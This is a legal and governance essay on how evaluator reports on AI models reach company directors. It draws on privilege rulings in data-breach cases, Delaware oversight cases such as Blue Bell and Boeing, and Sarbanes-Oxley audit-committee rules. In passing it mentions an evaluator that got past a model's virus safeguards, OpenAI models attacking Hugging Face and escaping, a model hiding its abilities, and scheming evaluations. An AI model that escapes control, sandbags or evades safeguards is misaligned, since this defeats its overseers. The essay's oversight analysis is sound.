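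An AI company could hire an evaluator in the same way. Suppose a law firm had hired the fictional evaluator who got past a model's virus safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts and advised against release. An outside lawyer would read the findings before the company's evaluation team did, and might not know whether 9 in 40 was alarming. The lawyer might also ask the evaluator to leave out its advice, because courts tend to see recommendations as a sign that the client wanted technical rather than legal help. The company's top lawyer might then give directors an oral briefing that didn't include the advice against release.

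The contract excerpts OpenAI has published cover work done for the company itself, not for its lawyers. A company has more reason to bring in lawyers after an incident, when it expects a lawsuit.

### Three reports that courts ordered companies to hand over

Hiring an investigator through lawyers often fails to protect the report from disclosure. In July 2019, Capital One, a US bank, confirmed that a hacker had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate "as directed by counsel". Mandiant sent its report to Debevoise first. A court still ordered the report disclosed, although Capital One and its lawyers appeared to have followed standard practice, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside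 Counsel* (2020).

Customers sued and demanded the report. A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce it, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020). The court determined the "driving force" behind the report by asking whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit.

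Litigation was clearly likely, but Capital One failed on the second question. Before the breach, it already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services and had classed the cost as "business critical". Afterwards, it paid Mandiant from that retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled the payments as legal expenses. The new agreement changed little except who directed the work and received the results.

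The next case concerned Clark Hill, a law firm that hackers attacked in September 2017. A former client, Guo Wengui, sued after his confidential information became public. Clark Hill's outside lawyers had hired the consultancy Duff & Phelps, and Clark Hill argued that the consultancy's work was separate from an ordinary investigation by eSentire, the law firm's usual security vendor.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that account in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021). It asked whether Duff & Phelps had prepared the report "because of" expected litigation, or whether Clark Hill would have needed something similar anyway. The judge read the report privately and decided that any firm holding sensitive material would want to know how hackers got in. There was no sign that eSentire had produced any findings. Clark Hill had also sworn that its understanding of the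 attack came solely from its lawyers and the consultants they hired, presumably to keep that understanding privileged. This undercut its claim that eSentire had done the ordinary investigation.

Clark Hill lost on attorney-client privilege too. The report contained pages of specific advice on tightening security, and the firm had shared it with IT staff and the FBI. The court concluded that the firm's real aim was to get cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice.

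Rutter's, a convenience store chain, received two security alerts in May 2019 and hired lawyers the same day. The lawyers hired the investigators Kroll the next day. In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania considered whether helping with litigation was the "primary motivating purpose" of Kroll's report. Kroll's contract described the purpose as finding out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and the court reasoned that Rutter's could hardly have expected to be sued over a breach it did not yet know had happened. The company's vice president of technology testified that he was not contemplating lawsuits at the time, and the company conceded that Kroll would have done the work regardless of any lawsuit.

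The attorney-client claim failed for similar reasons. Kroll's job included working with Rutter's IT staff to find and fix weaknesses, and Kennedys' *Another holding that a data breach forensics report is not privileged* explains that Rutter's could not show that legal assistance was the primary purpose.

These tests differ in wording, but each company lost mainly because it would have wanted the report even if nobody had sued. An AI company would have the same trouble with most evaluations, since it needs to know whether its safeguards work.

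### Target's two investigations

After a data breach in 2013, the US retailer Target ran two investigations. One was an ordinary inquiry into how the breach happened and how to respond, which Target did not claim was privileged. The other, by a separate team, informed the company's lawyers so that they could give advice and prepare a defence. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota examined the disputed material and upheld most of Target's claim of protection, which allowed the company to keep its report confidential.

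The US District Court for the District of Columbia later said Clark Hill's case differed from Target's in three ways. Target had actually conducted an ordinary investigation, had apparently not shared its lawyers' report as widely for other purposes, and had a report that did not focus on fixing the breach.

A company could run two investigations, one to produce a report for engineers and the other to produce one for lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues found that none of the lawyers they interviewed did this mainly to protect privilege, because it was too expensive and seemed unnecessary. Target ran its ordinary, non-privileged investigation because the payment card companies required one. At an AI company, a second team would also need access to an unreleased model and people who know how to test it, both of which are scarce.

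In a 2017 ruling about Experian, a credit-reporting company, the court protected a Mandiant report partly because Experian had not given the full version to its own incident response team. The court reasoned that the team would have received it if the report had been mainly about fixing the problem. This is worrying for anyone who wants findings to spread, because withholding the report from people who could use it counted as evidence that it was privileged.

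### Whether giving a report to directors waives protection

Giving directors a privileged report does not normally waive privilege, because the company is the client and directors act for it. Delaware courts generally treat directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers, so management usually can't use privilege to keep legal advice from a director unless that director has become the company's opponent.

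Capital One sent Mandiant's report to its board, about 50 employees, an outside accountant and four regulators. Severson & Werson list the Federal Reserve Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau among the regulators. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia treated this distribution as evidence that Capital One had wanted the report for business and regulatory reasons, and that the report had therefore never qualified as work product. The court did not decide whether sharing the report waived protection.

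Sending the report only to the board would probably have done Capital One little harm, especially if the directors had used it to decide how to defend the lawsuit. But directors at an AI company would mostly want an evaluator's report to decide whether to release a model, which is a business decision. The more useful a report is for that purpose, the harder it is to argue that the company commissioned it for litigation.

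Sharing a document with a third party outside the company can waive attorney-client privilege, although there is an exception for parties with a common legal interest. Work-product protection is harder to waive and may survive unless the company shares the document with an opponent. Courts disagree about whether giving a document to a regulator or law enforcement waives protection against private plaintiffs.

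Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside the board, so a cautious lawyer might advise against giving its trustees a privileged evaluation in case a court treated them as outsiders. The risk seems lower for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because it is part of the corporation's parent, and parent organisations and subsidiaries can usually share legal advice.

### What lawyers told researchers about breach investigations

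To study how this affects cybersecurity in practice, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They approached all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 public insurers' panels, which are lists of lawyers an insurer has approved in advance. They also approached large law firms, investigators and people whom interviewees recommended. Early participants were uneasy about being recorded, so one author took notes instead. The researchers later sent all participants a summary and asked for corrections.

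None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". The Capital One ruling made written reports rarer. One lawyer said that about 75% of his cases had produced them before the ruling, and that at most 25% did now.

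Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One explained that if a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a later breach through one of the other six would look like negligence. Some lawyers were more willing to request a report when the client's security had been good, so serious failures were less likely to be documented.

Investigators seem to be right that oral advice is not enough, though many lawyers thought it was. One investigator asked how he was supposed to read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block or allow. Others said that lawyers garbled technical advice when they passed it on, that staff who heard the advice later left, and that IT managers struggled to get money for improvements without a document to show senior management. A director who joined a board a year after an oral briefing would also have no written record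 of the advice.

The researchers warned that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who might have described more internal discussion of the findings. But interviewees on different sides of the work described the same habits, and many of the lawyers they did interview were describing their own conduct, so the habits are probably not rare.

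The evidence was more reassuring about security checks that companies commission before any breach. Courts rarely protect these from disclosure, but most interviewees thought companies still commissioned them because preventing an attack mattered more than the legal risk. Because the reports lacked protection, some lawyers removed "dramatic language" from them, and one had told an outside team to leave a terrible assessment as a draft and never finalise it.

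AI evaluations before a release are closer to these checks than to breach investigations. If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep commissioning evaluations even without privilege, but their lawyers may press for milder wording, which an evaluator that controls its own text can refuse.

### What a lawsuit over a 2026 incident could demand

If a business sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, the business could ask for the logs, the responders' messages from June about whether to stop the evaluation, and the employees' emails warning executives about poor monitoring. OpenAI could not make these records privileged merely by sending copies to its lawyers later. The lawyers' own advice on whether OpenAI was liable would be privileged.

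The plaintiff would also want whatever METR wrote when OpenAI asked it to investigate. OpenAI could argue that these documents are protected because it expected lawsuits by then. But it also needed to learn how its models had got out and how to prevent a repeat, and the courts in the breach cases treated that kind of need as ordinary business. OpenAI would also find it awkward to present METR as an independent investigator in public and as an assistant to the defence in court. The plaintiff could also subpoena documents from METR directly.

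Evaluations from before the attack would be even harder to withhold. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from the previous two years. The court ordered it to produce them, finding that the audits were normal business functions and that putting lawyers in charge of them did not change this. A company that tests every major model before launch could hardly claim that it does so because of a particular lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that even a legal requirement to carry out a check does not by itself make the check privileged.

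A plaintiff can read a public evaluation, such as METR's Frontier Risk Report, without a court order, and its date helps show when the company knew of a problem. The private reports that METR wrote for each company are confidential but probably not privileged, so a court could order a company to produce facts it had removed from the public version. Keeping such a report from the board would therefore give the company little protection in court.

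### What shareholders can inspect

OpenAI's corporation and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so their shareholders can ask to inspect some company records without first suing over suspected wrongdoing. A shareholder needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct by directors, and must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The right now covers mainly formal documents, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and materials given to directors in connection with actions they took. Shareholders could previously get emails in some cases. A court can now usually order further records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company kept no minutes,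 a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

A shareholder with a proper purpose could probably inspect an evaluator's full report if directors had it in their papers when they voted on a release. If executives received the report by email and gave the board a one-line summary, the shareholder would probably see only the summary. A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason to keep the report out of the board papers. A company could also argue that shareholders have no right to inspect a report that directors merely noted without taking any action.

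The company can withhold privileged passages, though Delaware courts sometimes let shareholders who show good cause see them. The company can also require shareholders to keep what they read confidential.

At OpenAI, papers for the Safety and Security Committee belong to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. An investor in the corporation therefore probably couldn't inspect them unless the corporation's own board had also received them.

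### The argument over candour

People may write more frankly when they don't expect an opponent to read what they write. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that companies need candour to improve their security, but that a frank assessment becomes "a roadmap for plaintiffs". Early theories about a breach can also be wrong. One chief executive immediately concluded that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun earlier. An AI evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities should be able to say so in a draft without that guess becoming the main issue in a trial.

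This is a good argument for protecting drafts and legal advice, but a weaker one for hiring evaluators through lawyers. In the breach cases, lawyers' efforts to protect candid reports often meant that nobody wrote one. Hiring evaluators this way may also help less than lawyers suppose, because most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and when they do, courts often order disclosure. Frontier AI companies' lawyers have more reason to worry, however, because these companies are bigger targets for lawsuits than the typical hacked business.

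### Separate legal advice and a safe harbour

One remedy that needs no new law is for the evaluator to write an ordinary report for engineers and directors, and for the company's lawyers to write a separate memo about what the report means for liability. The report would probably be open to discovery, but the memo would be privileged. The judge in the Premera case accepted that a document a lawyer drafted from the audits to prepare for litigation would be protected.

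A legislature could go further by creating a new privilege for the response to a cyber incident, as Schwarcz and colleagues propose. The privilege would apply whether or not a company involved lawyers. It would cover communications among the company's own technical staff, and the company could share a report with insurers, auditors or regulators without waiving it. In return, companies would have to disclose standard forensic evidence so that plaintiffs and regulators could still hold them to account. The researchers also suggest a rule that a company's response to a breach can't be used to prove it was careless beforehand. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs after an accident.

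Two federal statutes, from 2015 and 2022, already let companies share certain information about cyber threats and incidents with the Department of Homeland Security without waiving privilege, but neither was designed to get findings to directors.

A safe harbour for AI could borrow from these ideas. It might bar plaintiffs from using an evaluator's written recommendations to prove negligence, provided that the company gave the full report to its directors promptly and preserved the test results for discovery. (In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. That protects the researchers, but does nothing to keep their reports out of court.)

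A safe harbour could let a company read a warning, release the model anyway and then keep the warning from a jury. Schwarcz and colleagues rejected a privilege for checks before a breach for a similar reason, and because they found little evidence that companies avoided such checks without one. On that reasoning, a safe harbour would be easier to justify for investigations after an AI incident than for routine evaluations before a release. Even then, it should not cover a company that knew of a serious danger and did nothing.

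## What directors are legally bound to find out

Directors have a legal duty to make some effort to learn about serious problems, which Delaware courts call the duty of oversight. A company's lawyers may still want to keep an evaluator's report out of the board papers.

The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs its directors' duties. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as its state of incorporation, and OpenAI's corporation is also a Delaware company. Google's founders set up its parent, Alphabet, in Delaware in 2015. Meta still appears to be incorporated there, since investors recently sued its directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*.

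xAI is an exception, because SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Texas as its owner's home state. SpaceX also steers shareholder disputes to a Texas business court and to arbitration, and bars class actions. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes this arrangement as untested and says that lawyers expect a challenge.

### Two ways to breach the duty

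The duty takes its modern form from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, restated the two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

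- They completely fail to set up any system for reporting or control.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so they don't learn of problems that need their attention. Ignoring a "red flag", meaning a clear sign of wrongdoing, falls under this heading.

In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job; carelessness is not enough. The shareholders in *Stone* lost even though their bank had paid $50 million over failures to comply with a federal banking law, because the board had set up a compliance programme and received reports on it.

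Delaware law lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most companies do. The law doesn't allow this for disloyalty, which includes bad faith, so directors who act in bad faith may have to pay damages.

A claim that directors breached their duty of oversight belongs to the company, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its product hurt. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board must normally show that the directors can't decide impartially whether to sue. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, conceded that it might seem callous to treat a company and its investors as victims of fatal crashes. The duty of oversight therefore gives directors little legal reason to look into a danger that would hurt the public but not the company.

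### Blue Bell's listeria tests

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made little besides ice cream. The following account comes from the company's minutes and from a shareholder's complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage of the case.

Inspectors had been finding problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. In 2013 the company had five positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill. An outside laboratory reported more positive samples from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014. The board met on 29 January, and its minutes contain no record of the laboratory's results.

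Blue Bell had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. The board discussed sanitation once that year, in September, when an executive told directors that a recent audit by an outside firm "went well". Management had hired outsiders to test the plants, much as AI companies hire evaluators, but only the good news reached the board.

In February 2015 Texas health officials also found listeria in Blue Bell's products. The board met on 19 February but didn't discuss the finding. Directors first heard about it on 25 February, two days after a limited recall, and left the response to management. A month later, with more recalls under way, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. Blue Bell recalled all its products in April. Eight people fell ill and three of them died. The company shut its plants, laid off over a third of its workers and had to take an investment on poor terms to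 survive.

A lower court dismissed the claim against the directors, reasoning that Blue Bell had a monitoring system because it followed federal rules, used an outside laboratory, and had managers brief the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. The directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring management to report on it. Inspections and tests whose results reached only management did not amount to a system for informing the board. Strine wrote that directors must at least "try" to set up such a system for a risk that is "mission critical", as food safety was for Blue Bell.

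The ruling did not order Blue Bell to change anything. It let the shareholder proceed with his lawsuit and demand evidence.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, which was prone to failure. Boeing found in its analysis that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would need only four.

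According to the shareholders' complaint, none of the board's five committees was responsible for airplane safety. Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the directors. In summer 2018 a manager at the 737 factory warned the head of the programme that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Some employee complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board.

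On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the plane's MCAS flight-control software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own assessment matched. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors a week after the crash, telling them the fleet was safe and not mentioning MCAS. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system, he told the directors the story was "categorically false".

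The board's first call about the crash was optional. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the accident among other matters. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own. Less than two weeks later, on 10 March, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds. Boeing's board had no regular process for overseeing safety, and received only occasional updates, sent at management's discretion, that were "one-sided at best and false at worst". The first crash was also a red flag, and the directors had learned about it from the news even without a reporting system. After the second crash, a director sent an email proposing that the board devote a whole meeting to quality and safety, which helped show that directors knew what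 they should have been doing.

Boeing had already changed its reporting by the time of the ruling. In 2019 the board created a permanent safety committee, and the company set up a body to investigate employees' safety concerns and a way to bring them to directors. Muilenburg began receiving detailed weekly reports of possible safety problems. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the planes after the first crash. The directors later agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra.

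### Executives must pass warnings up

In both cases executives knew more than the board did. Laster (2023) ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that executives also owe a duty of oversight, mostly within their own areas of responsibility. The case concerned the company's head of human resources, who allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including a walkout in 30 cities, and harassed employees himself.

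Under the ruling, executives must deal with red flags in their area or report them upward. Red flags include information that a more senior executive or the board "would wish to have". An executive who gets credible information that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as someone else's job. Executives, like directors, are liable only if they act in bad faith.

At Anthropic, this duty would presumably cover the Responsible Scaling Officer. If an outside evaluator told him that a safeguard had failed and he deliberately hid the failure from the board, he could be in breach even if the directors were not.

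Shareholders would find it hard to enforce, however. Five weeks after his first ruling, Laster dismissed the claim against the McDonald's executive because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue him (Duane Morris, 2023). Claims against Boeing's executives failed for the same reason. If an executive keeps the board ignorant, the directors are probably innocent, so they usually decide whether the company sues.

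### Whether model safety is "mission critical"

Courts have extended the reasoning in *Marchand* to drug regulation and financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*. None of the rulings described here concerns an AI developer, but there is a strong argument for extending the reasoning to model safety at a company that mainly sells AI models. Anthropic would find that argument especially hard to deny, because its filing names the responsible development of advanced AI as its public benefit purpose. It doesn't matter that OpenAI is unlisted, since Blue Bell was also a private company.

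Alphabet and Meta have a better argument against it, because they earn most of their money from advertising. But a product does not have to be a company's whole business. Commercial airplanes brought in about 62% of Boeing's revenue in 2017 and 45% in 2019.

A bigger obstacle is that AI developers are far less regulated than Blue Bell and Boeing, which both had to satisfy detailed safety rules. Courts are more willing to fault directors for failing to monitor compliance with the law than for misjudging a business risk. A finding that a company violated legally binding safety rules would therefore fit the doctrine better than a finding that its model was dangerous.

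Even if model safety is mission critical, OpenAI and Anthropic probably meet the first part of the duty. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee hears about tests before major releases, and Anthropic's board receives regular Risk Reports. The court in *Marchand* asked only whether directors had tried to create a reporting system, not how well it worked. These rulings don't require a board to read an evaluator's own report instead of management's summary.

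### Whether an unread report is a red flag

In the earlier fictional example, an evaluator advised against releasing a model with weak virus safeguards. If executives withheld that report from the directors, the directors could not have consciously ignored it. Shareholders could still use the report to help show that the board had no real reporting system, as they did with the listeria tests at Blue Bell, but a single withheld report would rarely be enough.

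If an evaluator's report was in the board papers and nobody opened it, a court might find that the directors were only careless. They would be at greater legal risk if they had deliberately avoided reading it, or if someone had told them what it said.

Directors who read the report and accepted management's rebuttal would usually be safe, even if the rebuttal proved wrong. Boeing's directors got into trouble because they kept accepting assurances after a fatal crash and detailed press reports had given them reason to doubt the chief executive. The report might not qualify as a red flag, because shareholders normally have to point to evidence of misconduct, and building a model that can help with virology is not misconduct in itself.

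### How rarely these claims succeed

Judges still repeat Allen's remark that failed oversight is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Courts dismissed claims against General Motors' directors, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths, and against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in mortgage losses. Both companies had a system for monitoring risk. Even in Blue Bell and Boeing, the courts only let the lawsuits continue and did not find the directors liable.

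Shareholders also need evidence of what directors knew. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents before filing their complaint, and Zurn's opinion quotes directors' emails at length. Delaware has since narrowed its inspection rules, so shareholders bringing a similar case against an AI company might not get such emails.

Shareholders of OpenAI's corporation could sue its directors, but the attorneys general who supervise the nonprofit are more likely than shareholders to take enforcement action against the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

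### The incentive not to know

Suppose two AI companies each release a model that causes a disaster. The first company's directors received a quarterly safety summary from management that left out an evaluator's warning. The second company's directors received the warning from the evaluator, questioned management, and then approved the release. The second board did its job better but has more to explain, because shareholders can produce a dated document showing what its directors knew. The first board can say that it had a reporting system and relied on its executives in good faith.

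A cautious director might therefore prefer not to receive evaluators' reports directly, because even a lawsuit that fails can take years and embarrass the people it names.

The McDonald's case suggests that this fear is exaggerated. The company's directors had received warnings about harassment, but Laster dismissed the claims against them because the shareholders had not shown that the directors ignored the warnings or responded in bad faith. Directors who read an evaluator's warning, ask sensible questions and record their reasons would have a similar defence. Outside advice can also protect them. Strine listed a board's use of "third-party monitors, auditors, or consultants" among the facts that usually defeat these claims.

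Directors need records to use that defence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses the importance of documenting safety oversight in a form that the company can give to shareholders. But an injured customer could use the same records against the company to prove that it knew about the danger.

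## How financial auditors are required to report to audit committees

US law requires the auditor of a listed company's accounts to report to the board's audit committee, and federal rules list what the auditor must tell it. The duty of oversight, by contrast, doesn't oblige directors to read an outside expert's own report.

Financial auditors, like external AI evaluators, depend on a company's staff for evidence and may reach conclusions that embarrass those staff. Congress changed the rules for auditors' relationships with companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

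### Who hires and pays the auditor

The main provisions, in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78j-1), make a listed company's audit committee "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting. The company must pay whatever the committee thinks appropriate for the audit and for any lawyers or other advisers the committee hires. A finance chief who dislikes the auditor's conclusions can complain to the committee but cannot dismiss the firm or cut its fee.

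Every member of the audit committee must be an independent director, which excludes anyone who is affiliated with the company or takes consulting fees from it. Mark Zuckerberg couldn't sit on Meta's audit committee, for example.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, enforces the audit committee requirements through the exchanges. Under a rule the SEC issued in 2003, exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks them. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are already subject to the requirements, and Anthropic will be if its planned listing goes ahead. OpenAI is unlisted, so they don't apply to it.

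Congress also limited the auditor's other business with the company. An audit firm can't keep a client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit. The audit committee must generally approve tax advice and other permitted work in advance. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. An auditor who reports directly to directors could still tone down a report in the hope of more work, and these limits reduce the incentive to do so.

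Internal audit is the audit committee's second source of information about the company's controls. The *Audit Committee Guide* (2024) from Wachtell Lipton, a New York law firm, lists the performance of internal audit among the things the committee is expected to monitor.

### What the committee has to hear

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. The PCAOB adopted its standard on how auditors communicate with audit committees in August 2012 (SEC, 2012). The standard, now called *AS 1301*, covers the whole audit, from hiring the auditor to the final report.

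At the start of an audit, the auditor and the committee agree on what each is responsible for. The auditor gives the committee a letter setting out these terms every year, and should turn down the work if they can't agree. The auditor then explains the plan and timetable and discusses the significant risks, meaning the places where the accounts are most likely to be seriously wrong. It also asks the directors whether they know of anything relevant to the audit, including possible lawbreaking.

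Later the auditor reports on management's difficult judgements. It must tell the committee when the differences between management's estimates and those the evidence best supports suggest bias, even if each estimate is reasonable on its own. Suppose management estimates that customers will never pay $40 million of what they owe. The auditor's evidence best supports $50 million, but anything from $35 million to $65 million would be defensible, so the $40 million isn't an error. If five such estimates each raise profit by a similar amount, though, reported profit could be $50 million higher than the evidence best supports.

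The auditor must also tell the committee about:

- disagreements with management that could be significant to the accounts or the audit report, "whether or not satisfactorily resolved"
- serious difficulties during the audit, such as late documents, unavailable staff, unreasonable restrictions or too little time
- errors that management did not correct, and corrected ones that might have gone unnoticed without the audit
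- contentious questions on which the audit team sought advice from outside the team
- any concern about an accounting question on which management consulted other accountants

The committee also receives a draft of the audit report and the auditor's other material written communications with management, so executives can't withhold a critical letter from it.

The rule about disagreements is especially useful because an auditor must report a significant disagreement even if someone considers it settled. Before the Challenger launch, a NASA manager left out the engineers' dissent because he considered it settled. The only exception to the rule is a difference of opinion that arose from incomplete facts and was resolved when the auditor obtained the rest.

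Under rules like these, the fictional evaluator that got past a model's virus safeguards would have had to tell directors that it had only five days to test and that management disputed its severity rating.

Management can still explain some matters to the committee, including accounting policies, estimates and unusual transactions. The auditor can then go into less detail, but only if it takes part in the discussion and confirms to the committee that management described these matters adequately. It must also identify the accounting policies it considers critical, and cover anything management omitted or described badly. This seems a sensible compromise for AI companies too, because executives often understand the product best and would have to explain a finding in front of the evaluator who made it.

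The auditor can report orally or in writing, and must keep a record in its own files of what it said. That record could help a director who later disputes what the committee heard. The auditor must tell the committee everything in good time and before issuing its report. If something is urgent, the auditor can tell the committee's chair first and the other members later.

### Written warnings about weak controls

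The PCAOB's *AS 1305* requires auditors to report two kinds of serious weakness in a company's controls to the audit committee in writing. A material weakness creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly catch a material error in its accounts. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people overseeing financial reporting.

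For example, if one employee can both approve invoices and pay them, the auditor has to decide how large an error or theft could get through. If the problem is serious enough for either grade, the auditor must write to management and the audit committee before issuing its report, and state which grade it is. An executive who thinks the problem is minor can argue with the auditor, but can't change the grade in the committee's copy.

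If an auditor finds that the audit committee's oversight of financial reporting is ineffective, the auditor must tell the full board in writing.

Under the same standard, auditors should not state in writing that they found no significant deficiencies in a company's internal controls. They examined the controls only as part of checking the accounts, and readers might take more comfort from the statement than that work justifies. A one-line report that Apollo Research had found no scheming in OpenAI's models could mislead directors in the same way.

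AS 1305 applies when the auditor examines only the financial statements. At larger listed companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, under AS 2201. That standard has similar rules about reporting to the audit committee in writing, but it also requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion if there is a material weakness, which makes the weakness public.

### International standards

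Auditors in many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 260 covers what auditors tell "those charged with governance", a phrase that includes different kinds of boards. Auditors must report much the same things as under AS 1301, including significant risks, difficulties in the audit and their views on the company's accounting practices. They must also evaluate whether two-way communication has been good enough for the audit, and respond if it hasn't.

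ISA 265 requires auditors to report significant deficiencies in internal control, the standard's only serious grade, in writing to those charged with governance. Auditors normally report them to management as well, but can leave management out if telling it directly would be inappropriate, for instance because the finding casts doubt on the executives' honesty. If an AI evaluator discovered that executives had concealed an incident, it would have trouble bypassing them if its contract named only a staff contact.

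### Critical audit matters

Shareholders don't attend audit committee meetings, but the audit report tells them about some of what the committee heard. In most audits of US listed companies, the auditor must identify "critical audit matters". These are matters that the auditor communicated to the committee, or should have, and that meet two conditions:

- They relate to accounts or disclosures that are material to the financial statements.
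- They involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor.

In the bad-debt example, the auditor might name the estimate in the audit report, explain why it was hard to check, describe how they dealt with that and refer readers to the relevant part of the accounts. They wouldn't normally include the argument with management. The international standards have a close equivalent called key audit matters.

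Directors thus know that the hardest questions in the audit will probably become public, which gives them a reason to press management on those questions first. How much investors learn is less certain. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, commenters in 2026 disagreed about how useful these disclosures are. The regulator plans another review before deciding whether to change anything.

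### What an auditor must do about a suspected illegal act

If an auditor comes across signs of lawbreaking during an audit, section 10A sets out an escalation path that ends at the SEC:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act probably occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. This applies even if the act seems too small to matter to the accounts.
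2. The auditor tells the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable, and makes sure that the audit committee is adequately informed. It can skip this only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor then considers how the company responded. It must report directly to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that neither senior management nor the board has made sure of a timely and appropriate remedy, and that this failure will probably justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
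4. A company whose board receives such a report must notify the SEC within one business day and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns must still send the report by the same deadline.

If the board received the auditor's report on a Monday, the company would have until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it didn't, the auditor would have to send the report to the SEC by Wednesday, even if the auditor resigned to avoid a conflict.

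Congress also barred private lawsuits against an audit firm over what it wrote in a report it sent to the SEC under section 10A. The SEC can impose civil penalties on a firm that wilfully fails to send such a report.

Auditors and boards rarely reach the last steps. The SEC receives fewer than ten of these reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025), which summarises an SEC notice. The number could be low because the threat of a report gives boards a strong reason to fix the problem at step 2. It could equally be low because auditors seldom detect illegal acts, or find reasons not to call them material.

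Section 10A could in principle help with AI safety, because it covers violations of any law. If a listed AI company's financial auditor learned that the company had broken a safety law, it would have to make sure the audit committee knew, unless the violation was clearly inconsequential. But financial auditors are unlikely to notice a failed safeguard. Even if they did, a fine of a few million dollars would not be material to Alphabet's accounts, so the process would stop at step 2, with the committee informed but no report to the SEC.

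### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The reporting duties in AS 1301, AS 1305 and section 10A are still in force. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, which sets the first two standards, and transferred its work to the SEC. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, reported that on 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this provision needed 60 votes, which it had almost no chance of getting.

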